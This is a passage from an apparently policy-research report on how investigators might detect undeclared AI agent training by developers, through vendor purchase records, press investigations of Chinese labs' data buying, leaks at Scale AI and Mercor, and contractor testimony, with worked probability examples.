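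At the usual $200 to $2,000 a task, 1,928 tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Foody puts the cost of computing at about $500,000 for a similar run, in which another open model, GLM 4.7, trained on 1,800 tasks and went from 4.7% to 26.6% on the corporate law portion of the test. A developer may need fewer tasks for a visible gain, since Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) had already nearly doubled an open model's score with fewer than 1,000. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Mercor doubled the size of that set, the resulting model took first place in corporate law on the leaderboard of the time.

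These purchases improved models that could already act as agents. Qwen3.5 solved about a sixth of the test tasks before Mercor trained it on the 1,928 tasks. Skilled engineering mattered too. Mercor raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% without training, by fixing the software around the model.

The result is also well below the top score on Mercor's leaderboard, which is now 82.4%, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The two scores are only loosely comparable, because Mercor revised the test a week after the guide came out so that it no longer rewards noncommittal answers (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). But the gap is too large for the revision to matter much. A developer that wanted a leading agent would presumably have to buy far more, and so would be easier to notice.

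An investigator would struggle to choose a price threshold for screening purchases. A $5 million threshold would miss an order like Mercor's but flag the AI Security Institute, whose £5 million contract for research and evaluations is listed on Find a Tender, another British procurement site.

### Putting numbers on an order

The following figures are illustrative. Of 1,000 developers that have declared no agent training, 50 (5%) are running hidden programmes. Investigators find orders for long tasks with automatic graders at 60% of these 50 and 20% of the other 950.

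They will find 30 guilty buyers and 190 innocent ones. A developer with such an order therefore has a 30 in 220 chance of running a hidden programme, or about 14%. The likelihood ratio is 3. Among the 780 developers with no order on record, 20 are guilty, which is about 2.6%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Likelihood ratio of an order | Chance of a hidden programme if investigators find an order | Chance if they find none |
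|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Orders at 90% of hidden programmes | 4.5 | 19% | 0.7% |
| Orders at 30% of hidden programmes | 1.5 | 7% | 4.4% |
| Orders at 60% of innocent developers | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Orders at 5% of innocent developers | 12 | 39% | 2.2% |
| Orders at 2% of innocent developers | 30 | 61% | 2.1% |
| 1% of developers have hidden programmes | 3 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20% of developers have hidden programmes | 3 | 43% | 11% |

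For a developer that has placed an order, the result can change most through the innocent rate, which is the share of innocent developers who place the same kind of order. With that rate at a fifth, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 3 to 5 even if every hidden programme placed an order. Lowering the innocent rate could raise the ratio without limit. The share of developers with hidden programmes also matters a great deal, but investigators can learn it only from other evidence.

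Finding no order is reassuring only if a developer with a hidden programme would almost certainly have placed one that investigators could find. This is doubtful because so much material is free. Prime Intellect offers about 365,000 coding, terminal and search tasks, ready for testing or training, to anyone who installs its software. If free tasks meant that only 30% of hidden programmes placed a detectable order, a clean record would lower the probability of a hidden programme only from 5% to 4.4%.

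Investigators can reduce the share of innocent developers they flag by using a stricter definition of a suspicious order. Suppose they counted only orders for thousands of tasks that the vendor had tailored to one unreleased model. They might then find such orders at 30% of hidden programmes and 3% of innocent developers. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and a match would raise the probability of a hidden programme to about 34%. However, they would miss 70% of hidden programmes.

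Combining vaguer signs, such as task length, number of programs and breadth, would not give the same result, because the signs overlap. A long office task, for example, tends to involve several programs anyway. If each sign had a likelihood ratio of 2 and the signs were independent, the ratios would multiply to 8, for a probability of about 30%. If the three always appeared together, they would count as only one sign, and the probability would be about 10%.

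### What a ban would do to the signal

Most of the innocent purchases in these examples happen because training agents is legal, and every leading American developer does it openly and sells the results. An investigator learns nothing from finding that OpenAI bought office tasks, since OpenAI already offers an agent that uses a browser.

Even a rule that only required developers to declare agent training would help, because investigators could set aside purchases by those who had declared and examine the rest. The remaining buyers would include testers and companies that believed, rightly or wrongly, that their product was only a tool. The fewer of these there were, the more strongly a remaining purchase would suggest undeclared agent training.

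A general ban on training autonomous agents would require the companies that now buy tasks for coding and office agents to stop. If the share of innocent companies placing such orders fell from 20% to 2% and nothing else changed, an order would raise the probability of a hidden programme to 61%.

Developers that kept training in secret, however, would buy more carefully. If investigators found orders at only 20% of hidden programmes, the likelihood ratio would be 10 instead of 30. An order would then raise the probability of a hidden programme from 5% to about 34%, and a clean record would lower it only to about 4%. A ban that most developers obeyed would also leave fewer hidden programmes to find. If 1% of developers were in breach instead of 5%, the same order would raise the probability to about 9%, nine times the starting figure, but the buyer would still probably be innocent.

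To keep useful products legal, legislators might well write an exemption into the ban for customer-service software that handles one company's orders and refunds. Purchases of task sets like CoreCraft's 1,000 tasks would then stay lawful and common, even though training on those tasks made Surge's model better at using tools in other kinds of work.

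## What did reporters find out about Chinese labs' purchases from American vendors?

In 2026, journalists and analysts with no legal powers tried to learn which Chinese AI labs were buying training material from American data vendors, and what the material was. Their work is the closest thing so far to a real trial of purchase monitoring. They found good evidence of a large trade and named nine vendors. But only one of their findings was backed by data pointing to the seller, the buyer and the product together, and most of the news came out months after the purchases.

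None of this reporting said that the sales were illegal. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but no current rule stops a vendor from selling training data to a Chinese lab, according to *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk. Critics want such a rule. *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covers a report that calls the sales a national security risk.

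The labs weren't hiding their agent work. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all release models that can use tools, and Kourabi and Patel note that the training system behind Moonshot's Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once. So these investigations can show how much outsiders learn about purchases, and how soon, but not whether a purchase would expose a secret agent programme. A ban might make purchases harder to find, because salespeople would talk less freely. But it might also help, because employees would have more reason to report an illegal sale than a lawful one.

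### The size of the trade

Forbes published the main investigation, by Anna Tong, on 5 August 2026. Its best-known finding is that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. This is a second-hand estimate. Two entrepreneurs in the business gave Forbes the number and said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The executives presumably knew what their own companies spent but would have had to guess at their rivals' budgets.

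Forbes also had figures for two vendors, which allow a rough check. AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, of which $310 million to $400 million probably came in the second quarter. Two percent of that is $6 million to $8 million, or roughly $25 million to $32 million a year. If AfterQuery's figure is also annual, the two companies together account for around $80 million, or about 16% of the $500 million.

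The other 84% would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors. That is possible, since Surge alone takes in roughly $1 billion a year or more, but no published figure connects it to any particular seller.

One account suggests that the labs rely less on vendors than the total implies. After visiting Chinese labs, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his notes that he had heard the data industry's quality was relatively poor, that building environments in-house was often better, and that researchers spent a meaningful amount of their own time doing so (quoted in bayesiansapien, 2026).

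Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a Chinese survey of the executives who run AI data, describes the opposite trend at ByteDance. Over about eighteen months, the company went from relying on its own apps and labelling teams to buying heavily from outside at high prices.

Both could be right, because a lab could spend $83 million, the average per lab, and still make most of its environments itself. That average is about a twelfth of the roughly $1 billion a year that each leading lab spends on such services, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025).

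The $500 million covers data labelling in general, and Forbes did not say how much of it went on environments. For anyone enforcing a rule on agents, that is the most important missing number. Even 1% of the total would matter, because at no more than $2,000 a task it would buy at least 2,500 tasks, more than Mercor needed to improve Alibaba's Qwen model substantially.

### Who sold what to whom

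Forbes had documents linking Turing to ByteDance. It also described communications that suggested purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but didn't identify what Alibaba was buying. Material like this is much better evidence than a market estimate because it comes from the people doing the deal. But without knowing what was bought, we can't tell whether it was for training agents, since Alibaba could have been paying for experts to grade chatbot answers.

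Three months later, on 11 November, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Of the reported findings, this is the most useful for judging purchase records, because such environments have few uses other than training or testing AI agents. EconoTimes's summary of the investigation gives no date, price or number of tasks for the sale.

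The same investigation named eight other companies in connection with Chinese labs: Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk said that the type of work and the evidence varied by company. Its reporting falls well short of establishing that all nine sold agent environments.

The evidence that Surge sold to Chinese labs is weaker. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said they thought Surge was selling environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to these environments had played a huge part in improving the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They don't say how they know. At least some of this seems inferred from what the models could do, because they add that better slide decks and spreadsheets are a direct result of more reinforcement learning.

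That argument is reasonable as evidence of training but weak as evidence of purchases, because a lab that makes its own tasks, as DeepSeek did with code from GitHub, would also end up with a better model. Outsiders can also infer a purchase from a model's abilities only if they can try the model. If they can, and it is good at office work, its abilities are already strong evidence of agent training, so a purchase record adds little.

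American vendors have also trained Chinese models themselves. Mercor trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Surge trained Z.ai's GLM 4.6. Both are open models that anyone can download, so neither project shows that Alibaba or Z.ai was a customer.

### Vendors looking for customers, and customers for vendors

Several reports describe vendors' efforts to sell to Chinese labs rather than completed sales. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, has travelled to China to meet lab executives, and Mercor has hired a manager for customers in the region, according to Roko's Basilisk. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

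The Information had earlier reported that Appen, one of the oldest data-labelling companies, was increasingly serving Chinese model builders as American demand proved unreliable. Appen is Australian, so even an accurate list of American vendors would not cover every company that supplies Chinese labs.

American sales teams went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual customers, and found Chinese labs there with lists of what they wanted to buy. Tencent's list included data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

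A request like this could be more useful to an investigator than an invoice because it describes what the buyer wants the model to learn, and it exists before the buyer has anything to train on. Vendors that turn down the work may also see it. But it doesn't show that anyone filled the order. ChinaTalk warned about environments for cybersecurity or biology, but said its investigation hadn't established that the reported sales covered either. It also cautioned that coding work doesn't necessarily give a model the skills for cyberattacks.

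### What the companies said

Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, while AfterQuery and Surge said they don't disclose their customers. None of them denied doing business with Chinese labs, but that is weak evidence that they do. A vendor with no Chinese clients might well give the same answer, because its clients expect confidentiality.

The New York Post followed up at the end of August with the four vendors it named (Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing), but none replied, according to *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026).

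According to the Russian business site RB.RU, the founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales, and Mercor's chief executive later denied that it was helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. His denial does not settle whether Mercor sells to Chinese labs. The critics had commercial reasons to speak up, although Scale had itself given up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national-security grounds.

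Rival vendors are an underrated source for this kind of monitoring. They go to the same conferences and bid for the same contracts, so they often know who is buying. They also gain if a competitor gets into trouble, which gives them a reason to share what they know but also to exaggerate, so monitors should check their claims.

### One investigation, many headlines

By the autumn, the $500 million figure had appeared in about half a dozen places, almost all of which relied directly or indirectly on Forbes. The New York Post used the Forbes estimate. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) then retold the Post's story, as did *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) from Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. These articles add political reaction but no new evidence about the sales.

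Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also left out some of the earlier reports' uncertainty when it argued in September for restricting the sales. It put the labs' spending at "over $500 million", where Forbes had said about $500 million. It also cited SemiAnalysis as having written that Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, omitting the original "we think", though it introduced the point as something experts had speculated about.

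ChinaTalk's new data on Mercor and Alibaba is consistent with the communications that Forbes described and adds information they lacked. The two findings support each other unless both outlets had the same source, which is possible.

### How late the news came

No published account includes a contract date, so any estimate of the delay between purchase and publication has to rely on other evidence, such as model release dates. A lab must have bought a model's training material before releasing the model. Z.ai released GLM-4.6 on 30 September 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November.

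| Purchase | When it took place | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge environments for Z.ai (suspected) | before 30 September 2025 | 6 January 2026 | more than 14 weeks |
| Surge environments for Moonshot (suspected) | before 6 November 2025 | 6 January 2026 | more than 8 weeks |
| Chinese labs' second-quarter spending at Mercor | April to June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 5 to 18 weeks |
| Mercor coding environments for Alibaba | probably before 5 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | probably more than 14 weeks |
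| ByteDance's turn to outside suppliers | from about April 2025 | 5 August 2026 | about 15 months |

In the Alibaba row, we assume that the communications in the Forbes story concerned the same purchase that ChinaTalk identified. In the ByteDance row, we treat the Forbes story as the first detailed report of the company's purchases from American vendors. The real delay may be longer, since ByteDance was already negotiating with Scale in 2024.

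Most of these figures are minimums. A lab needs time to train on what it buys and test the result, so the suspected Surge sales probably took place a few months before the models came out. A fair guess is that three to eight months pass between a single purchase and a news story about it, and more than a year before outsiders notice a change in a company's buying habits. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the purchases that reporters never found.

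News coverage comes too late to give the early warning that Wasil and colleagues want. By the time Kourabi and Patel wrote about Surge, anyone could download the two models that its environments had supposedly improved. Coverage is more useful for helping inspectors decide where to look next. A lab that bought coding tasks in the spring will probably want harder ones by the autumn, and it may still be buying from the same vendor.

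### What a subpoena could have added

A congressional committee or a regulator with subpoena power can compel companies to hand over documents and their staff to testify. That would mainly have added detail to what reporters found. Mercor's contracts with Alibaba would show the dates, prices and number of tasks, and the specifications would show whether any of the work involved cybersecurity or biology. The vendors' ledgers would show actual sales, split between environments and everything else, in place of the $500 million estimate.

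There would be few enough contracts to read. If each contract in Mercor's second-quarter Chinese sales was worth $300,000 to $500,000, the range that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen, there would be between 12 and 27 contracts.

Officials might not have needed a subpoena to ask vendors about their Chinese customers. Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, as 观察者网 notes, and Mercor won a federal contract in July. Government buyers could have made disclosure of Chinese customers a condition of those contracts. Michael McCaul, the Republican congressman whom King interviewed, wants to go further and make vendors choose between federal contracts and Chinese customers. In 2025, Hovde suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, monitor data-labelling companies, partly because foreign investors in them might gain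 access to valuable American data.

Speed would have improved less. If a regulator had collected every vendor's sales records 30 days after the end of each quarter, it would have learned of a purchase one to four months after it was made. Forbes got Mercor's second-quarter figure about as quickly, but the regulator would have received every vendor's figures every quarter without relying on leaks. To learn of a purchase before training began, the regulator would need notice before the vendor delivered the material.

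A subpoena also works only on companies that officials know about and can reach. Journalists had to find the nine vendors first, and some of them would be unfamiliar to most officials. American investigators would struggle to compel a lab in Hangzhou or Beijing to explain what it did with the tasks.

The vendor may not know either, especially if it sold a ready-made dataset. The seller of such a dataset can send the files without ever seeing the buyer's model, unlike a vendor that tailors tasks to an unreleased model. Chinese labs are the most eager buyers of ready-made datasets, according to Roko's Basilisk.

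## What have leaks from data vendors exposed?

The reporters who traced sales to Chinese labs relied largely on people willing to talk, but in two other cases outsiders obtained a vendor's own files. Scale AI left working documents open on the web until June 2025, and attackers downloaded data from Mercor in March 2026. These exposures revealed much about chatbot training but very little confirmed information about agents.

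### Scale AI's open documents

Scale ran projects for major clients through Google Docs and left some of the files readable by anyone with the link. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* (Ticong, 2025). Some were labeled "confidential", and outsiders could edit some of them.

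Scale tried to disguise its clients' names but was inconsistent, and Google's branding still appeared on some files, so the clients would have been easy to identify. The Google material included at least seven manuals that listed weaknesses of its chatbot Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and gave contractors instructions for addressing them. Meta's files contained labelled audio clips for teaching a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound. Other documents described at least ten projects for xAI, including Project Xylophone, which had 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of topics.

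All of this work was for chatbots. The 700 prompts give a rough idea of one project's size, but Ticong mentions no contract values or dates. Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024, so the Bard manuals were probably at least 16 months old when Business Insider wrote about them.

An analyst looking for agent training in these 85 documents would have found none and might have wrongly concluded that Google wasn't training agents. Google had already shown Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, in December 2024. It must have trained that agent in-house, with another vendor, or through Scale projects the documents didn't cover.

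The contractor records might have been more useful. Spreadsheets listed thousands of workers' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". An investigator could have used the addresses to find workers to interview, although contractors often have to guess who the client is. Scale responded by opening an investigation and disabling public sharing from the systems it managed.

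### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free and widely used program that connects applications to AI models. A group known as TeamPCP planted credential-stealing code in two versions of the program. Those versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), but Mercor says it was one of thousands of companies affected.

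A gang using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data and offered it for sale. Mercor confirmed the attack within days but did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor gave a fuller account on 25 June in a public statement, where it said its investigation was complete (Mercor, 2026), and in a letter to contractors (Mercor, 2026, *Notice of Data Breach*).

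| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What others have claimed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | Someone had access to some systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data | Lapsus$ says it has the data | How Lapsus$ got it |
| Amount of data | No figure | About 4 terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database and some 3 terabytes of video and identity documents | The true total |
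| Contractors | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive data affected | More than 40,000 people exposed, according to a lawsuit | The exact number |
| Clients' projects | "Very limited" impact on customers' information | Unconfirmed online reports of stolen datasets and project details | Which projects, and whether any involved agents |

The two accounts of the contractors are compatible, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The four-terabyte figure is less well supported. The Next Web wrote that Mercor had found a loss of this size, but attributed its breakdown of the data to court filings and the hackers' claims. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents contractors, repeats the figure. The plaintiffs presumably took it from the attackers too, so its appearance in a legal complaint is little additional evidence.

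Contractors filed the first class action on 1 April, and Mercor faced at least seven by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. They also accuse Mercor of monitoring those computers and sharing the results with clients. Mercor denies the allegations, and coverage into July mentions no ruling or settlement. If a case goes far enough, the plaintiffs could demand project records through the court. Those records would lawfully give them some of the same information as the leak, though judges often let companies keep trade secrets under seal.

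Among the large clients, Meta reacted most strongly. In early April, two sources told WIRED that Meta had paused all work with Mercor indefinitely (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets at Risk*). OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

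Mercor's statements are hard to reconcile with this. In June, the company said all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Its chief executive repeated this in July and claimed that every company in the "Magnificent Seven" group of technology giants except Tesla was a customer, which would include Meta (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). He may have been counting former customers, and Mercor may not regard Meta as a frontier lab. Either way, an investigator couldn't rely on such statements to establish who is buying at a given time.

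### What an analyst could have learned from the breach

The clearest detail about a particular project came from the disruption after the attack. WIRED learned that contractors on Chordus, a project for Meta, had been told Mercor was reassessing the project's scope. Chordus was meant to teach models to check their answers against several internet sources.

That gives the client, the kind of task and an approximate date, but not the amount of work. It also leaves open whether Chordus was agent training. WIRED's one-line description fits a model that acts over several steps, deciding what to search for, reading the results and searching again, but it also fits a model that does the bounded task of comparing a set of web pages it is given.

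WIRED described Chordus within about a week of the intrusion, while the contractors were still waiting to hear whether it would resume. News of the sales to Chinese labs took months to come out, and the Bard manuals were even older when they came out.

The stolen files may also contain projects labelled with clients' names, according to ajing (2026), a personal blog based on published accounts of the stolen samples. The records reportedly listed tasks, grading criteria and assigned experts, with dated copies covering several months. Much of the work involved comparing or grading written answers, but some concerned agents, including checks on AI-written software fixes.

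If this is accurate, someone with the files could answer most of an analyst's questions by counting the tasks, seeing when the work took place and reading what the model had to do. The blogger also says that Mercor kept projects for testing models separate from projects for training them, so that test answers didn't leak into training data. An investigator often can't tell from an order alone whether the work is for testing or training.

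Nobody has publicly verified these details. The blogger treats records of agent sessions marked "claude" as evidence of work for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. But Mercor also runs other companies' models to compile its own leaderboard, so a record with that label may not come from an Anthropic project.

The files probably also omit a lot. Mercor says the damage was limited because many customers have its contractors work on the customers' own platforms. A complete copy of Mercor's systems might therefore show that a client hired 200 accountants but not what they did. A developer with a secret project would have an obvious reason to keep the work on its own platform.

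### How much leaks can contribute

These two exposures happened within about 18 months in a market with roughly 40 known vendors, which is about a 3% chance per vendor per year. At that rate, a developer with twelve vendors would have about a 33% chance of being affected by a leak in a given year, compared with 3% for a developer with one, assuming that leaks at different vendors are independent.

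This is a crude estimate. It leaves out small exposures, and both known cases involved very large vendors, which have more staff and are more attractive to attackers. An attack on shared software such as LiteLLM can also expose several vendors at once. The true risk is probably higher at a company like Mercor and lower at a start-up with ten employees.

Most leaks would also fail to expose a hidden programme. If only one in four contained recognisable agent work and identified the client, the one-vendor developer's annual risk of exposure would fall below 1%. The absence of a leak is therefore almost no evidence that a developer has no hidden programme.

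What leaks expose depends on the vendor's security and on luck, not on whether a client has broken a rule. Scale was careless with its documents. It is less clear whether Mercor was careless, because it was breached through a program that thousands of other companies used. Developers with something to hide would presumably be more careful about how vendors handle their files, so leaks are likely to expose lawful projects more often than unlawful ones.

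It can also be hard to tell whether a leak is authentic. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told WIRED that he saw nothing in the sale posts to connect the seller with the original Lapsus$ gang. Sellers of stolen data have a reason to exaggerate what it contains, and could mix in old or invented files. A rival or a foreign government might plant a false record to provoke an inspection.

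Even a few false records would make a match much weaker evidence of a hidden programme. In the earlier invented example, investigators found tailored orders at 30% of hidden programmes and 3% of innocent developers. If forged or mislabelled files also attributed such an order to 3% of all developers, with or without a hidden programme, the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to about 5.4. A match would then raise the probability of a hidden programme from 5% to about 22%, compared with 34% if every record were genuine.

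Meta's departure suggests that it thought Mercor held information worth protecting, but it would have had the same worry about its chatbot work, so the departure doesn't help confirm any claims about agents. WIRED's account of Chordus is better evidence because it came from internal messages about a live project and didn't depend on what the gang was selling.

Each leak also makes a repeat less likely. Scale turned off public sharing. Mercor says it has tightened its network controls, begun rotating its access keys and added round-the-clock monitoring. Mercor's explanation of why the damage was limited also gives clients a reason to move more work onto their own platforms. If they do, the next breach at a vendor would reveal less.

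Stolen tasks could enable undeclared agent training, and a developer that used them would leave no invoice with any vendor. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the asking price for non-exclusive use of Mercor's data was allegedly $1 million, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. He expects developers a little behind the leaders, especially in China, to try to get the data.

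Unlike purchase records, leaks can reveal work that never involved a purchase. In April 2026, Meta began collecting detailed data on workplace activity to improve its AI systems. It paused the programme in June after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible company-wide* (2026). Records of people using software are well suited to teaching a model to use it, and a search of vendors' sales would have missed this programme.

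### Whether investigators should use stolen files

The two cases raise different ethical questions. Business Insider read documents that Scale had left publicly accessible, whereas the Mercor data was stolen and reportedly includes contractors' passport scans, Social Security numbers and recorded interviews. Every extra copy of the files puts the contractors at greater risk, and buying the data would also reward the attackers and fund further attacks.

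Using leaked data carries serious legal risks too. Under American trade-secret law, someone who acquires a secret knowing it was stolen can be liable even if they took no part in the theft. Privacy law may restrict how an organisation uses the leaked personal records. A government that welcomed stolen evidence would also have less reason to stop the hackers who supply it.

Journalists and governments sometimes use such material. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. He had taken no part in the recording, and the call concerned a matter of public interest. But the Court left open whether the same protection would extend to trade secrets, and a data vendor's project files may well qualify.

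Germany's intelligence service paid several million euros for customer data taken from a Liechtenstein bank, and prosecutors used it in 2008 to pursue tax evaders. In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that such data could be grounds for searching a suspect's home.

That precedent suits evidence from leaks. A regulator that read about a suspicious project in the press could demand the contract and task specifications from the vendor and base its case on those. Its staff would not need to handle the stolen copy, and checking the vendor's books would probably expose a forged record.

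## What could contractors and annotators testify to?

The people who write tasks for data vendors can describe the work in detail, and they see it before any model has trained on it. Few could say for certain who the client was or what it did with the material. An investigator would usually need several contractors from different parts of a project who were willing to risk their income by talking.

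### What a worker sees

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* (2026). Projects have codenames, and managers call the customer "the client". One woman, Katya, joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote chatbot prompts, ideal replies and checklists for scoring other replies. Nobody told her whose model the work was for or why it was needed.

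Of the jobs in Dzieza's article, the one that Mercor calls world-building bears most directly on agents. A group of bankers, lawyers or consultants acts as a team at an imaginary company with its own email, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more documents about a business decision, such as whether a mining company should start building data centres. Another group then looks for tasks that a model fails when it works inside this company, and writes the grading criteria.

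Someone who had done either job could tell an investigator that the client was interested in how well a model handles office work across several programs, which an invoice might not show.

Other jobs reveal less. A former tutor called Ernest marked, to the millisecond, when people started and stopped speaking in short recordings. He assumed this would help a chatbot hold a conversation, but he didn't know. Ruth Fowler, who describes her work in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), began by scoring a chatbot's replies to users on a scale of 1 to 5. She had 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months, so she could compare many projects but probably knew little about each.

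Annotators in poorer countries may know even less. When Dzieza reported from Kenya in 2023, workers were working on projects with names like Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. They found the work through Remotasks, which Scale AI set up to train labellers in Africa and Southeast Asia. According to Wikipedia, Scale kept Remotasks as a separate brand to protect clients' confidentiality, so a worker might not know the vendor's real name, let alone the client's.

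### How workers identify the client

Some of Scale's contractors told Business Insider that they had worked out who their clients were by recognising the wording of the instructions, seeing a logo or asking the chatbot what it was.

A logo is fairly good evidence of who the client is, because it probably got there by mistake. The chatbot's answer about who developed it is much weaker evidence. Models sometimes name the wrong developer because their training text includes other chatbots' replies. Even a correct answer identifies only the model's developer, who may not be the client, since a client may well want to test its rivals' models on the same tasks.

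Workers sometimes learn the client's name without having to investigate. A graphic designer in Dzieza's article knew that she was tagging Instagram videos for Meta, along with about 5,000 other people.

A worker who knows only a project's codename can still give useful testimony if someone else can connect that codename to a company. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that Project Lily, in which contractors read people's ChatGPT conversations, was for OpenAI. After that, anyone who remembered working on Lily could say the work was for OpenAI.

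### What a worker can't see

Project Lily also shows how hard it is to tell what the work is for. Cox writes that the contractors read the conversations to improve OpenAI's models, while Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) says the purpose is evaluation. Both may be right, and the contractors would do the same work for either purpose.

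Mercor used imaginary companies both in its APEX-Agents benchmark and in the tasks it trained Alibaba's Qwen model on. A consultant who spent a week inventing one of these companies also couldn't have told from the work whether it was for the benchmark or for training.

The best clue to training would come from a contractor who stayed long enough to see the client's model improve and the managers ask for harder tasks. Many contractors don't stay that long. Mercor, for example, paused Katya's first project two days after she started and then cancelled it.

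A worker also cannot see how big the project is. According to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, a single set of grading criteria often takes ten hours or more to write, and developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of sets for one training run. At ten hours each, a contractor working full-time for twelve weeks would finish about 48 sets, or roughly one in every 2,000 of an order of 100,000.

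Well-known whistleblowers have usually known much more about the wrongdoing than a contractor or annotator would. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% knew its general scope and nature. At least 90% were employees of the organisation responsible, most of them mid-level staff or executives. The sample contains only well-known, successful cases, so it would leave out people who knew a small part of the story and didn't succeed. Still, it suggests that one contractor's account would rarely be enough.

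### Putting accounts together

Several contractors can establish more than one because they know different things. In this invented example, three people describe the same project.

- The first heard a manager name the developer on an introductory call. The investigator is 80% confident that this developer is the client.
- The second spent four months writing tasks, and managers wanted harder ones each time the model improved. The investigator is 80% confident that the tasks were for training.
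- The third built imaginary offices. The investigator is 90% confident that the model was meant to act as an agent.

No account on its own supports the claim that this developer was training an agent. If the three judgements are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%.

Suppose a fourth contractor, who missed the call, reports seeing the developer's logo in the instructions, and that this report is four times as likely if the developer is the client as if it is not. The odds that the developer is the client then rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%, and the probability of the whole claim rises to about 68%.

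If the fourth contractor had only heard the same call, the figure would stay at 58%. The manager might have been guessing, and everyone who listened would repeat any mistake the manager made.

The calculation also assumes that all the contractors worked on the same project, which may be hard to check. Dzieza found workers so worried about breaking their agreements that they replaced project codenames with new ones when they talked online, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

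Small details can also help with the size of a project. One group in Dzieza's article was called Management Consulting World No. 133. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks, and the same method would work here:

estimated total = highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ how many numbers were seen) − 1

The number 133 alone gives an estimate of 265 worlds. If three contractors reported the numbers 40, 87 and 133, the estimate would be about 176. This method works only if the vendor numbers its worlds in order from 1 and the witnesses' worlds are a fairly random selection. An estimate from one number is very rough, but it still provides information the contractor didn't have.

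A non-profit called Psst already matches accounts in a similar way. According to TIME, people in technology companies and government can leave information in its online "safe" and ask its lawyers to do nothing until someone else reports a similar concern. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, and 55 employees used a test version of the safe. Both numbers are small for the whole technology industry. To help with data work, such a service would also have to match people by client or codename, because contractors on the same project may work for different vendors.

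### What silences or distorts testimony

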